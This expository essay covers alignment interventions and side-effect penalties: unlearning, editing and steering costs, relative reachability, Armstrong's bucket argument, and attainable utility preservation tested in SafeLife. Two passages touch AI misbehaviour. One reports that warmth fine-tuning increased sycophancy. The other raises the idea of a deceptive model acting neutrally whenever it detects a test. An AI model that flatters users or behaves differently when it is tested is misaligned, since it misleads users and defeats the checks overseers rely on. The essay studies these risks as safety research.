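# Separating what to protect from how representations are organised in alignment interventions

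## The two questions and a way to write them down

An alignment intervention is a change that developers make to an AI model to bring its behaviour closer to what people want. They may train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, remove hazardous knowledge from it, correct a fact it has learned, or adjust its internal signals while it runs. These changes usually affect more than developers intend, because a model stores everything it has learned in one large collection of numbers, its parameters, and many of its abilities depend on the same ones.

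Anyone who plans a change of this kind therefore faces two questions. The normative question is which behaviours matter, and how much. The empirical question is which behaviours share internal structure, so that changing one changes another. A behaviour here is anything a model does that someone can test and may want to keep or change, such as solving arithmetic problems or refusing harmful requests.

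An edit by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), described in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, raises both questions. Language models sometimes recite passages of their training text word for word, which causes copyright and privacy problems. The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to stop this in OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters. They ran about 20 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text through the model and estimated, for each direction in which a layer's parameters can move, how much a small movement would change the model's predictions on average over that text. In three layers, they kept the directions with the largest average effect and deleted the rest. They reasoned that the effects of mechanisms shared by many texts add up in the average, while each memorised passage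 uses different directions, whose effects nearly disappear when averaged.

The edit reduced verbatim recall as intended. The original model completed 99.9% of a set of training passages verbatim, while the edited model completed 3.4% of them and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations. Scores on logical reasoning benchmarks stayed at 95% to 106% of their earlier level. But scores on factual questions answered from memory fell to between 74% and 86% of their earlier level, and scores on arithmetic-heavy mathematics fell to between 66% and 74%. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave the sum as 220 instead of 260.

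Whether that is a good trade depends on who wants the model and for what. A company facing copyright claims might accept it, but the maker of a mathematics tutor would not. Measurement can't settle their disagreement, but neither could have predicted from their priorities alone that arithmetic would suffer and logic would not. Merullo and colleagues found this by testing. They leave the reason open, suggesting that the model may have memorised its sums or that exact calculation may need directions that little else uses.

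### Activations, directions, features and entanglement

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer is the model's activation there. It typically holds thousands of numbers, so an activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion in which the numbers change together.

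Many researchers suppose that some of these directions carry meaning. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the supposition as a sum:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the activation for a text x. Each z is a feature, a number measuring how strongly a property is present in the text (how much it discusses cats, for instance), and each a is the direction in which the model represents that property. A headline about a Wimbledon final would have high values for tennis, the players it names and England, and zeros for nearly all other features.

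There are far more properties worth recording than there are dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. They overlap, so a push along one is partly a push along others. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied which directions end up close together. They trained small networks to compress lists of words that occur together in Wikipedia text, a setting where the true features are known in advance. When compression was tight, or when training penalised large parameters, words that often occur together received neighbouring directions. For example, "Christmas" lay near "December", and the twelve months formed a circle. The overlap even helped the networks, because the presence of one word is evidence for the other. This kind of closeness reflects the statistics of the training text, not how much either word matters to anyone.

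Researchers still disagree about whether real models have a definite set of features. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Earlier studies found that changing only the random starting point can change the list, and that a broad feature can split into narrow ones as the list grows. Peng and colleagues found more stability than those studies suggest. About 70% of the features in lists of roughly 4,000 had matches in each of five longer lists, which had up to 131,072 features. They tested two embedding models, which produce vectors for comparing texts, so the result may not carry over to models that generate text.

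Researchers can study side effects before that dispute is settled. The study depends on representational structure, meaning the measurable facts about which behaviours use the same activations, directions or parameters, and much of this can be measured without a complete inventory of features. Two behaviours, or two bodies of knowledge, are entangled when they share activations, directions or parameters. Usage varies somewhat. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), a paper on removing knowledge from models, uses *knowledge entanglement* to mean the semantic connections within a domain, which is closer to a fact about the subject matter than about the parameters.

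### Unlearning, editing and steering

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) catalogues 48 techniques for adapting models. The most familiar is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples.

Unlearning removes knowledge of a chosen domain. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* defines the aim as a model that no longer answers queries about the domain but performs as before on general data. Practitioners commonly use a forget set, which is data containing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which is data on which performance must not drop.

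Model editing replaces one piece of knowledge with another. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) treats editing and unlearning as the same optimisation problem with different targets. Editing moves the model towards a new answer (the paper's example is that Paris is the capital of Germany), while unlearning moves it towards a blank.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its parameters unchanged. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which computes a steering vector by taking the average activation on prompts that express a behaviour and subtracting the average on prompts that suppress it. The method then adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer for every token the model reads or writes.

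### The cost of a change

Let d stand for an intervention, written as the list of changes it makes to the parameters. Let D_b(d) be the damage that d does to behaviour b, and let w_b be the protection weight of b, a number for how much damage to that behaviour counts. The total cost is then

C(d) = Σ_b w_b D_b(d)

and the developer looks for the cheapest d that still achieves the intended effect. Damage to behaviours outside the intended effect is collateral damage.

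For small changes the damage has a simple form:

D_b(d) ≈ ½ dᵀF_b d

F_b is the model's Fisher matrix on inputs that exercise b. It is the average of ggᵀ over many such inputs, each paired with an output y sampled from the model's predictions. The gradient g lists how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the log-probability of y. The product dᵀF_b d is large if d changes parameters that strongly affect the outputs on those inputs, and zero if it changes only parameters that don't affect them.

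"Damage" here means change in the outputs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution departs from another. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) gives the average divergence between the outputs before and after the change as half of dᵀFd, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the size of d. There is no linear term in d because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing changes. Doubling a small change therefore roughly quadruples the damage.

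The same form holds for steering, which adds a small vector v, scaled by α, to the activations. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives a divergence of about (α²/2) vᵀGv, where G replaces F and measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to the activations. So d can stand for a change to parameters or to activations.

The notation is an expository device for comparing methods whose inventors describe them in quite different terms. Nobody has computed an F_b for every behaviour of a large model. The notation penalises any change in outputs, including improvements, and some of the reasoning scores in the OLMo-2 experiment went up. It is also accurate only for small changes, and deleting many directions from three layers is not a small change.

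The cost combines values that someone has to choose, the w_b, with measurements that could be wrong, the F_b. Under the approximation, the cost becomes ½ dᵀHd, where H = Σ_b w_b F_b is a single matrix, and we can't separate the values from the measurements by looking at H alone. For example, an entry of 4 in H may come from a behaviour that is very sensitive to a parameter and has weight 1, or from one that is a quarter as sensitive and has weight 4.

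### An example with two behaviours

Suppose a developer changes two parameters by amounts x and y, and achieves the intended effect whenever x + y = 1. Damage to behaviour A is 2x² and damage to behaviour B is y²/2, so each behaviour depends on a different parameter.

With equal weights, the developer minimises 2x² + y²/2. Substituting y = 1 − x and setting the slope to zero gives 4x = 1 − x, so x = 0.2 and y = 0.8. A loses 0.08 and B loses 0.32. If the developer values B sixteen times as much as A, the condition becomes 4x = 16(1 − x), and the solution becomes x = 0.8 and y = 0.2. A then loses 1.28 and B loses 0.02.

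Suppose instead that both behaviours depend on both parameters in the same way, so that each suffers damage 2x² + y²/2. However much the developer cares about A relative to B, the weighted total damage is a multiple of that expression, so the change that minimises it is always (0.2, 0.8). Each behaviour then loses 0.40.

Real cases presumably lie between these two. The table adds one such case, in which each behaviour depends on the other's parameter half as strongly as the other behaviour does.

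| Damage to A | Damage to B | Weights | Cheapest change (x, y) | A loses | B loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x² | y²/2 | equal | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 2x² | y²/2 | B sixteen times A | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.28 | 0.02 |
| 2x² + y²/4 | x² + y²/2 | equal | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 2x² + y²/4 | x² + y²/2 | B sixteen times A | (0.31, 0.69) | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 2x² + y²/2 | 2x² + y²/2 | any | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

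Weights affect the result only where the structure of the representations allows more than one solution. Under partial entanglement, the sixteenfold weight still changes the result, but it lowers B's loss only from 0.36 to 0.33.

The example also shows that the summed matrix H is not enough to tell whether behaviours are separate or entangled. Separate behaviours with weights of 1 each and fully entangled behaviours with weights of one half each produce exactly the same H. A developer who has only H will find the change (0.2, 0.8) and a total loss of 0.40 in both cases, and cannot tell that in one of them B could have been spared almost entirely.

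### Three mistakes

Reading value off structure means mistaking what is frequent, high in variance or close in representation for what matters. The OLMo-2 edit shows how this might happen in a model. Among the factual relations that Merullo and colleagues tested, accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarest relations, fell by 78% relative to the original model. The researchers were studying memorisation and reported these losses themselves. A developer would make this mistake if they treated the researchers' ranking of directions as a ranking of importance and released the edited model.

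A different mistake is reading structure off the list, which means assuming that behaviours listed separately can be changed separately. Someone who switches off the circuit marked "hall lights" to change a bulb may find that it also powers the refrigerator. Developers who give a chatbot a friendlier manner often make a similar assumption, treating manner as a separate goal from accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested that assumption in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They fine-tuned five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the content the same, and the probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. When they retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, accuracy did not consistently fall, so the fine-tuning process alone does not explain the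 loss.

Ong and colleagues measured the problem on a larger list of 67 behaviours, from concision to the detection of harmful intent. They steered three open models towards each behaviour that responded to steering, and scored all the others. Steering a single behaviour shifted roughly 22 to 33 others, and the table of effects had only about five effective dimensions, the largest of which was a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers express more uncertainty, while steering towards expressing uncertainty made them less thorough. A similarity score cannot predict this difference because it is the same in both directions. This is a good reason to measure damage by its effects on behaviour rather than by the distance between two directions.

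Default weights are weights that nobody chose. A teacher who averages five tests, three of them on algebra, makes algebra count for three fifths of the final mark, perhaps without deciding that it should. Statisticians face the same problem when they combine many indicators into one country ranking. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) says that "weights are essentially value judgements" whichever technique produces them, and that equal weighting is still a weighting. It also warns against giving indicators less weight just because they correlate. In an index of how ready firms are for electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. Whether they measure one thing or two depends on what the index is for, and can't be settled by the correlation alone. A statistician who reduces their weights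 because of the correlation alone has replaced default weights with a value judgement inferred from the structure of the data.

In AI models, default weights often come from the reference sample, the texts or states on which a method measures what must stay the same. A Fisher matrix is an average over inputs. If a share π_b of the sample exercises behaviour b, and each input exercises only one behaviour, the matrix for the whole sample is exactly Σ_b π_b F_b, so the shares act as weights. In the two-behaviour example, a sample in which B is sixteen times as common as A leads to the change (0.8, 0.2) and a loss of 1.28 for A, even though nobody decided that A was less important. The key covariance, which editing methods use to determine what to leave unchanged, is an average over a layer's inputs, so it introduces weights in the same way.

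Separating the w_b from the F_b does not make the measurements free of values, because someone has to choose the inputs on which to measure F_b, just as the designer of a side-effect penalty has to choose a description of the world. A parameter that doesn't affect the model's behaviour on any of the chosen inputs will look free to change. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, make a related point about interventions on activations. Some interventions leave every output unchanged, so they are harmless to anyone who cares only about outputs. Because others can cause dormant changes in behaviour that a test misses, it is hard to establish in practice which changes have no effect. They argue that whether a change is harmful depends on the claim one wants to make about the model.

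The warmth experiment illustrates how much the measured damage can depend on the inputs. The warmer models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. On the researchers' factual and medical questions, the gap between the warmer and original models was 7.43 points, and it widened to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. All of these are reasonable samples of "answering correctly", but a developer who measures damage only on the standard tests gives zero weight to cases where the user is sad.

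## The bucket of water: whether a side-effect penalty can do without values

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The designer writes the reward function, a rule that scores each state of the environment. If the designer rewards a robot only for crossing a room quickly, the robot has no reason to go round a vase in its way. The designer could add the vase to the rule, and then the lamp and the cat, but could never list everything the robot should avoid harming.

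A side-effect penalty is a term in the objective that lowers the agent's score for changes beyond its task. Some researchers hoped to base such a penalty on facts about the environment alone. If that worked, designers could prevent damage without first deciding what matters.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed charging an agent for the options it destroys. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In the simplest version, this is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from x to y. A discounted version shrinks by a factor such as 0.99 for every step the journey takes, so a state that has become slow to reach counts as partly lost. The penalty for being in state s, compared with a baseline state s′, is

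d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The formula averages how much harder each state y has become to reach over all |S| states of the environment, counting states that have become easier to reach as zero. The agent receives its task reward minus β times this average, where the designer sets β. Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it incurs a far larger penalty than walking round it.

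The baseline represents the world without the agent's interference. The DeepMind researchers tried three candidates for it in small grid worlds. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent is penalised for changes it did not cause. In a world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner, the agent took the dish off the belt because the diner's eating it would have removed options. The second candidate is the state that would have arisen if the agent had done nothing from the start. In a world where the designer rewards the agent for rescuing a vase from a belt, the agent facing the discounted penalty collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, as would have happened without it. The third candidate is the state that would have arisen if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. This baseline avoided both faults, but doing nothing is sometimes a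 poor standard. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, which would spill any coffee in the car, so an agent that drives would not be penalised for spilling it.

Another world compared two penalties. The agent had to push a box out of its way, and the quickest way to do this left the box stuck in a corner. The cruder penalty, which considers only whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, gave both possible pushes the maximum penalty, so the agent pushed the box into the corner. Relative reachability penalised that push more because it made more states unreachable, so the agent took the longer route.

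So counting states can work, at least in worlds with few states that the researchers designed to illustrate the problem. The researchers also used values to choose β. For each penalty in each world, they tried eight settings and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw.

The factor 1/|S| gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues remark at the end of their paper that "we often value the reachability of some states much more than others", and suggest a separate weight for each state, perhaps learned from human feedback. A review by Naiff and Goel (2023), *Low-impact agency*, gives the general form:

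d(s; s′) = Σ_r w_r f(V_r(s′) − V_r(s))

Here r ranges over a set of reward functions, V_r(s) is the most reward the agent could collect under r starting from s, w_r is a weight, and f turns each difference into a penalty. Relative reachability uses one reward function per state, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state, and weights them all equally. Attainable utility preservation, a method by Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses a chosen set of reward functions and penalises gains as well as losses.

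The general form resembles the cost C(d) = Σ_b w_b D_b(d), with lost options in place of damaged behaviours. The structure to measure is now which options in the environment disappear together. The weights are still a separate question, and equal weights are still a default choice.

### Three reasons to care about a bucket

Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, used a thought experiment to challenge the hope for a value-free penalty. A robot has to reach a destination and can get there by wading through a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the front of the pool, and its balance of salts differs slightly from the pool's. The fastest route is to run through the pool, kicking the bucket into it. The question is whether kicking the bucket into the pool is reversible.

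If people care only about roughly how much water the bucket holds, the kick is perfectly reversible, since anyone can refill the bucket from the pool. If they care about the exact balance of salts, undoing the kick takes a lot of difficult work. If they care about those particular molecules, nothing can undo it. Armstrong illustrates the three cases with ordinary water, water that someone has carefully balanced for an industrial purpose, and water from the last bath that the speaker's adored husband took before he died.

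The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Nearly every action is irreversible if every detail counts.
2. People call an action reversible when they can return to a state so similar that they don't care about the difference.
3. What they care about can vary while the bucket, the pool and the kick stay the same.
4. A measure that considers only the bucket, the pool and the kick therefore gives the same answer in all three cases.
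5. The right answers differ. The robot must leave the bathwater alone, but it may kick over ordinary water, and it should do so if enough depends on its speed.
6. So a measure that gives the right answers must contain some information about human preferences.

Going round the bucket takes the robot only a few extra seconds in the story, but the same caution fails as a general policy. A robot that avoided every action with a large irreversible effect on some possible goal could do almost nothing, because almost any action damages some possible goal beyond repair. For example, someone could want every blade of grass on a lawn to stay unbent, and then the robot could not cross the lawn.

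This rebuttal is decisive only against an outright ban. Relative reachability imposes a penalty, so an agent will still act if the reward is large enough. But without information about preferences, the penalty is the same for all three buckets. Krakovna stated the objection this way in a comment on the post, and Armstrong called it an excellent summary.

### Looking at consequences instead

Step 4 is the weakest. It holds for a measure that covers only the pool, but the three cases differ outside it. In one, a factory needs its water, and in another, a person is in mourning. Perhaps a measure could detect such differences without anyone specifying what matters.

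Michael Cohen suggested that costs might do this. Suppose the penalty covers a wide range of goals. For most of them, a new bucket with the same salts is as good as the old one, so the loss from kicking is roughly the cost of making the mixture again. The agent would then take more care with expensive mixtures than with cheap ones. Cohen was unsure whether attainable utility preservation works this way in practice. If it does, it protects the industrial water. It does little for the bathwater, because few goals depend on those particular molecules, and if all goals are weighted equally, those few add little to the penalty.

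Donald Hobson offered a more elaborate proposal based on information. He calls a fact about the world a good descriptive measure if knowing it confines one's predictions to a compact set of possible futures. Total energy is one, and so is the phase of the moon, which helps to predict tidal power and the migration of moths. A scrambled code computed from the exact positions of all objects is a bad measure, because after a second it is almost useless for predicting anything. Hobson would give the robot an hour to act and another hour to undo the action. An action counts as reversible if the robot could bring all the good descriptive measures close to what they would have been had it done nothing. If slightly different salts in a bucket's water would make a nuclear reactor explode, the explosion would affect many good measures, so the robot would leave that bucket alone and kick an ordinary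 one.

Armstrong answered that this resembles entropy, where a physicist treats many microscopic arrangements as one macrostate. But what people treat as the same state varies too much for a single grouping to work. If any liquid will do, they can replace the water with purple-tinted alcohol and lose nothing, whereas any change is irreversible if the bucket holds the husband's bathwater.

Hobson replied that the relevant difference lies in the consequences, and that the amount of energy an action predictably affects could serve as a rule of thumb. Under this rule, the robot could shuffle an already shuffled pack of cards, but it could not twitch its elbow in just the way that causes a hurricane. The rule handles the reactor and the elbow well, but it misses the mourner's grief, which involves very little energy.

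The same rule fails in the other direction in an example that Naiff and Goel take from earlier work. An AI notices that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that within a billion years this will shift the planets' orbits by amounts it can estimate. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. A designer who measured importance by mass or energy would be inferring value from structure. Hobson presented the proposal as a rough sketch and said it would not be surprising if nothing like it worked.

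### A narrower purpose

Turner thought that Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly. Turner agreed that it is very hard to look at the world and work out what would leave people minimally affected, but said that attainable utility preservation does not attempt this. On Turner's account, impact is a change in someone's ability to get what they want, and a change in the world matters only if it affects that ability. For example, rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the world enormously without giving anyone a reason to mind.

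On this view, an agent is dangerous if it destroys or takes over people's power to get what they want, while one that spills the wrong bucket is a nuisance its owners can correct. Turner expected the agent to go round the bucket anyway, because kicking it would disturb most of the goals in the penalty. Turner saw no real risk in that caution.

Krakovna replied that the phrase "what we want" in the definition creates a dilemma. If the designer uses information about human preferences to specify what we want, the measure is not value-free, and Turner and Armstrong agree after all. Without that information, nothing guarantees that the measure treats a precious bucket differently from a worthless one. Turner found the summary cogent but saw a deeper disagreement about what an impact measure has to achieve.

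Armstrong's argument is strong against anyone who wants a penalty to match human judgement about ordinary side effects, but much weaker against someone who only wants to prevent catastrophes. Hardly anyone shares the mourner's interest in the bathwater, whereas people with nearly any set of values lose if they can no longer correct a powerful machine. A penalty might protect that ability without anyone having to decide how much the water's salts or sentimental value matter.

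### Where the weights could come from

Krakovna's own answer to the bucket problem was to have the designer add values to the penalty. A designer can adjust β, the strength of the whole penalty relative to the task. If the robot is running to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, a low β lets it kick the bucket on the way. A designer can also weight the states or reward functions inside the penalty to set how much the bucket's contents matter in themselves.

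An example with three reward functions shows why β alone is not enough. The first rewards having a full bucket, the second having the original balance of salts, and the third having the very same water. Kicking the bucket reduces the attainable reward by 0 for the first, 0.6 for the second (because restoring the salts is slow) and 1 for the third. β is 1, and the shortcut is worth either 0.3 or 0.7 to the robot.

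| Weights | Penalty for kicking | Shortcut worth 0.3 | Shortcut worth 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the amount of water counts | 0 | kick | kick |
| Only the salts count | 0.6 | go round | kick |
| Only the very same water counts | 1 | go round | go round |
| All three count equally | 0.53 | go round | kick |

With equal weights, the robot behaves the same way whoever owns the bucket. It either goes round water that nobody wants or kicks over the bathwater, and changing β only moves the point where it switches from one error to the other.

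*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an industrial version, in which an AI system runs a chemical plant and its designer rewards production and penalises the mass of waste released. The system may then pick a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of something harmless, such as oxygen. A very strong penalty shuts the plant down, and a weaker one still risks toxic waste. The designer needs a different weight for each kind of waste.

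Someone has to supply those weights, but Krakovna pointed out that the designer can try to infer them from the starting state instead of asking people. Lindner and colleagues summarise a method by Rohin Shah and others for learning what people care about by assuming that they have already arranged the world to suit themselves. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have taken care not to break it.

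The method uses an explicit assumption, which others can dispute, to draw conclusions about value from facts about the world. The assumption is less reliable in some cases than in others. A bucket by a pool may have stood untouched because someone treasures it or because nobody has thought about it for a month. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that people rely on similar hints, since something precious is unlikely to be in a cheap-looking container, unattended and in the way. Krakovna and colleagues would expect the method to interfere with other people's actions, as the agent did with the sushi, because it takes the starting state as its baseline. The method also needs a list of features to describe the state.

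Armstrong and Krakovna ended up agreeing that a penalty needs some information about human preferences, but they both expect it to need less than a full account of human values would. Armstrong expects this because people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact.

### A description is already a choice

Choosing the list of features is itself a decision about values. Another commenter on the bucket story observed that in a practical system somebody decides how to model the environment, and this determines which concerns anyone can express. If the system does not track salt levels, nobody can instruct it to protect them. Anyone who describes the world in a way that makes some preferences impossible to state has already partly chosen among preferences, even if the task seems neutral. Armstrong replied that this was exactly the argument.

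In the general formula, a reward function can depend only on what the state descriptions include. Leaving salt out of them therefore has the same effect as giving every reward function about salt a weight of zero, but a reviewer is less likely to notice because the zero doesn't appear in the formula.

The penalty can also give more weight to an object because the designer described it in more detail. Imagine a world with a vase, intact or broken, and a floor, clean or permanently scuffed. There are four states. Breaking the vase makes two of them unreachable, as does scuffing the floor, so relative reachability gives either action a penalty of 0.5. Now suppose the designer also records which of four shelves the intact vase stands on, and the agent can move it between them. The vase has five possible conditions and the floor has two, which makes ten states. Breaking the vase now makes eight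 of them unreachable, so its penalty rises to 0.8, while scuffing the floor makes five unreachable and its penalty stays at 0.5.

Krakovna doubts that a designer could avoid the choice by recording everything. A penalty over every physical detail would mostly track things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. Recording only what people can perceive would leave out most of these details, but it might also leave out poisonous gas.

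### Objective, safe and useful

Shah went further than Armstrong, with a conjecture that also covers the narrower purpose. In a discussion of Turner's method, Shah doubted that any impact measure could be at once objective (independent of human values), safe (ruling out every catastrophic plan) and non-trivial (leaving the agent able to do something useful).

The other properties are easy to get if one is given up. Suppose an agent can get a reward of at most 1 from its goal and gets 0 by doing nothing. Shah's example of a useless measure gives a penalty of 2 for any course of action except doing nothing. This measure is objective and safe, but the agent never acts. A penalty of zero is also objective and lets the agent be useful, but does nothing to make it safe.

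In support, Shah asked readers to suppose that people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, would then have been a catastrophe, and it is hard to see how a measure with no information about values could have ruled it out. Turner answered that a low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, for instance by switching it off. Turner added that human goals are not the kind that one defeat ruins permanently. This is plausible, but it makes the defence of an objective measure depend partly on what people value.

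Shah acknowledged that the conjecture had no proof and that the argument so far was not strong enough to convince everyone. He meant it as a test, and any new proposal should explain how it passes. Turner had worked on the method for only two months and thought it far too early to declare the goal impossible. He warned that it is easy to confuse "it can't be done" with "I don't see how to do it".

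Turner also noted that one feature of the method might soften the conflict. An agent can achieve little once people switch it off, so any action that makes them more likely to do so changes what the agent can expect to achieve and is penalised. The agent would therefore take some account of human approval without needing a list of preferences. Shah welcomed this but replied that the more a method depends on approval, the less objective it is. Turner later gave up a longer list of requirements for impact measures and judged Shah's three to be about right, though accepting them does not mean accepting that they conflict.

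Krakovna came to agree with Shah. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, she said that a measure that is both value-free and useful is probably impossible, though she wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example. She also thought it mattered little if the measure wasn't value-free. Preferences can enter through the representation on which the designer defines the measure, the weights on different options, or both. She conceded that building a measure on human preferences might be no easier than learning human values in general. She tentatively suggested that a separate term for low impact might make the reward function easier for people to interpret.

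### Checking that an optimiser plays no favourites

Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, doubts that impact measures will do much to restrain AI systems directly and proposes using them for inspection instead. Suppose developers could split a model into an objective and an optimisation procedure that works out how to achieve whatever objective it receives. They could then examine the objective for its values, and would only have to verify that the procedure is value-neutral, meaning that it serves no objectives better than others. Hubinger worries that an AI might be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to specify. Even if it did what each user asked, resources would drift towards those goals and away from the rest of what people want.

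The proposed test gives the procedure each objective in a set and records how much more value it achieves than doing nothing would. The standard deviation of these gains measures the lack of neutrality. It is 0 if three objectives gain 5 each, and about 3.3 if they gain 9, 5 and 1. Attainable utility preservation averages the size of the changes, which is 5 in both cases, so it would treat them alike.

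The proposal depends on separating values from machinery inside a model, but one commenter did not expect optimisation and objectives to be cleanly separable. The same commenter was unsure whether neutrality makes sense without reference to a particular environment. Another suggested that a deceptive model might behave neutrally whenever it detects the test. Hubinger replied that the test concerns the algorithm inside the model, not its outputs, although a model that plans ahead could still attempt such a trick.

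Choosing the set of objectives also requires value judgements. If the set contains both making paperclips and building perpetual motion machines, every competent procedure will look biased, because no amount of skill helps with the second. The choice of units matters too. In the example with three equal gains, measuring one objective in units half as large changes the gains to 5, 5 and 10 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 2.4, though the procedure is the same. Hubinger assumes comparable units and leaves to future work how to avoid needing a set that contains every value people care about.

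## Random goals as a side-effect penalty in the game SafeLife

The dispute over value-free penalties relied mostly on thought experiments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained an agent with such a penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. They used attainable utility preservation, Turner's method of penalising an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Their penalty used a single other goal, which a neural network had produced from random play. The agent spared many fragile patterns that an ordinary agent destroyed, although nobody had told it about them.

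### The formula

Under attainable utility preservation, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward as the designer wrote it. The sum runs over N auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function R_i. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect under R_i if it took action a in state s and then maximised R_i. Later rewards count for less, and in the 2020 experiment each step of delay multiplied a reward by 0.97. The action ∅ is doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

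The auxiliary goals are used only to measure how much an action matters, and the agent does not pursue them. Suppose the agent could collect 12 points under its one auxiliary goal after waiting a step, but only 9 after smashing something. With λ at 0.1, the penalty for smashing it is 0.3. Because the penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, an action that let the agent collect 15 points instead of 12 would be penalised equally.

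Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty is small for actions that are easy to undo. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor of 0.97 limits the total for any goal to about 33 points. If the agent can always get from either of two states to the other within two steps, its attainable reward differs between them by at most 1.97, whatever the goal. So the penalty for pushing a crate aside is small if the agent can push it back. But the penalty for an irreversible action isn't guaranteed to be large. Permanently destroying something incurs no penalty if none of the chosen goals depends on it.

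### The game and the training

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a game that grades agents on both the reward they collect and the side effects they cause. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In the version that *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) describes, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and every other cell stays as it is. The agent walks around this grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. The rules do not change cells in the eight squares surrounding the agent, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

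Some tasks reward the agent for building grey cells in marked areas, and others for removing red ones. Green cells earn nothing in either kind of task. The side-effect score, which the agent never sees, compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. Leaving them all alone gives a score of 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

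The training had four stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps in a set of eight levels, while the researchers stored what it saw.
2. They shrank these views, converted them to shades of grey and trained an autoencoder on them. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses its input and a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. Here the encoder had to compress each view to one number.
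3. That number became the auxiliary reward. Over a million steps, a value network learned how much of it the agent could attain after each possible action.
4. The researchers froze the value network and trained a new agent for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty. They raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty too soon escapes it by doing nothing.

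For comparison, they trained an agent with the same learning algorithm but no penalty. They repeated the training 18 times per task, over four sets of levels, and tested the agents on their training levels.

### Results

The table gives the penalised agent's results relative to the unpenalised one.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Build grey cells in a world that is otherwise still | 27.8% | higher |
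| append-spawn | Build grey cells while spawners keep producing yellow ones | 39% | 111% |
| append-still | Build grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| prune-still-easy | Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |

The result on append-spawn is the most impressive, because the world there changes by itself and small disturbances can spread. The agent trained with the penalty also received more reward, although Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce task performance. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning towards the task, but they don't know why a goal generated from random play would do that.

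The benefit varies a lot. The largest reduction came on append-still-easy, the only task on which the researchers tuned their settings. When they ran the default settings on that task again as part of a wider comparison, just over half of the side effects remained, compared with 27.8% before. Their data suggest the outcome depends on which levels the game happens to generate.

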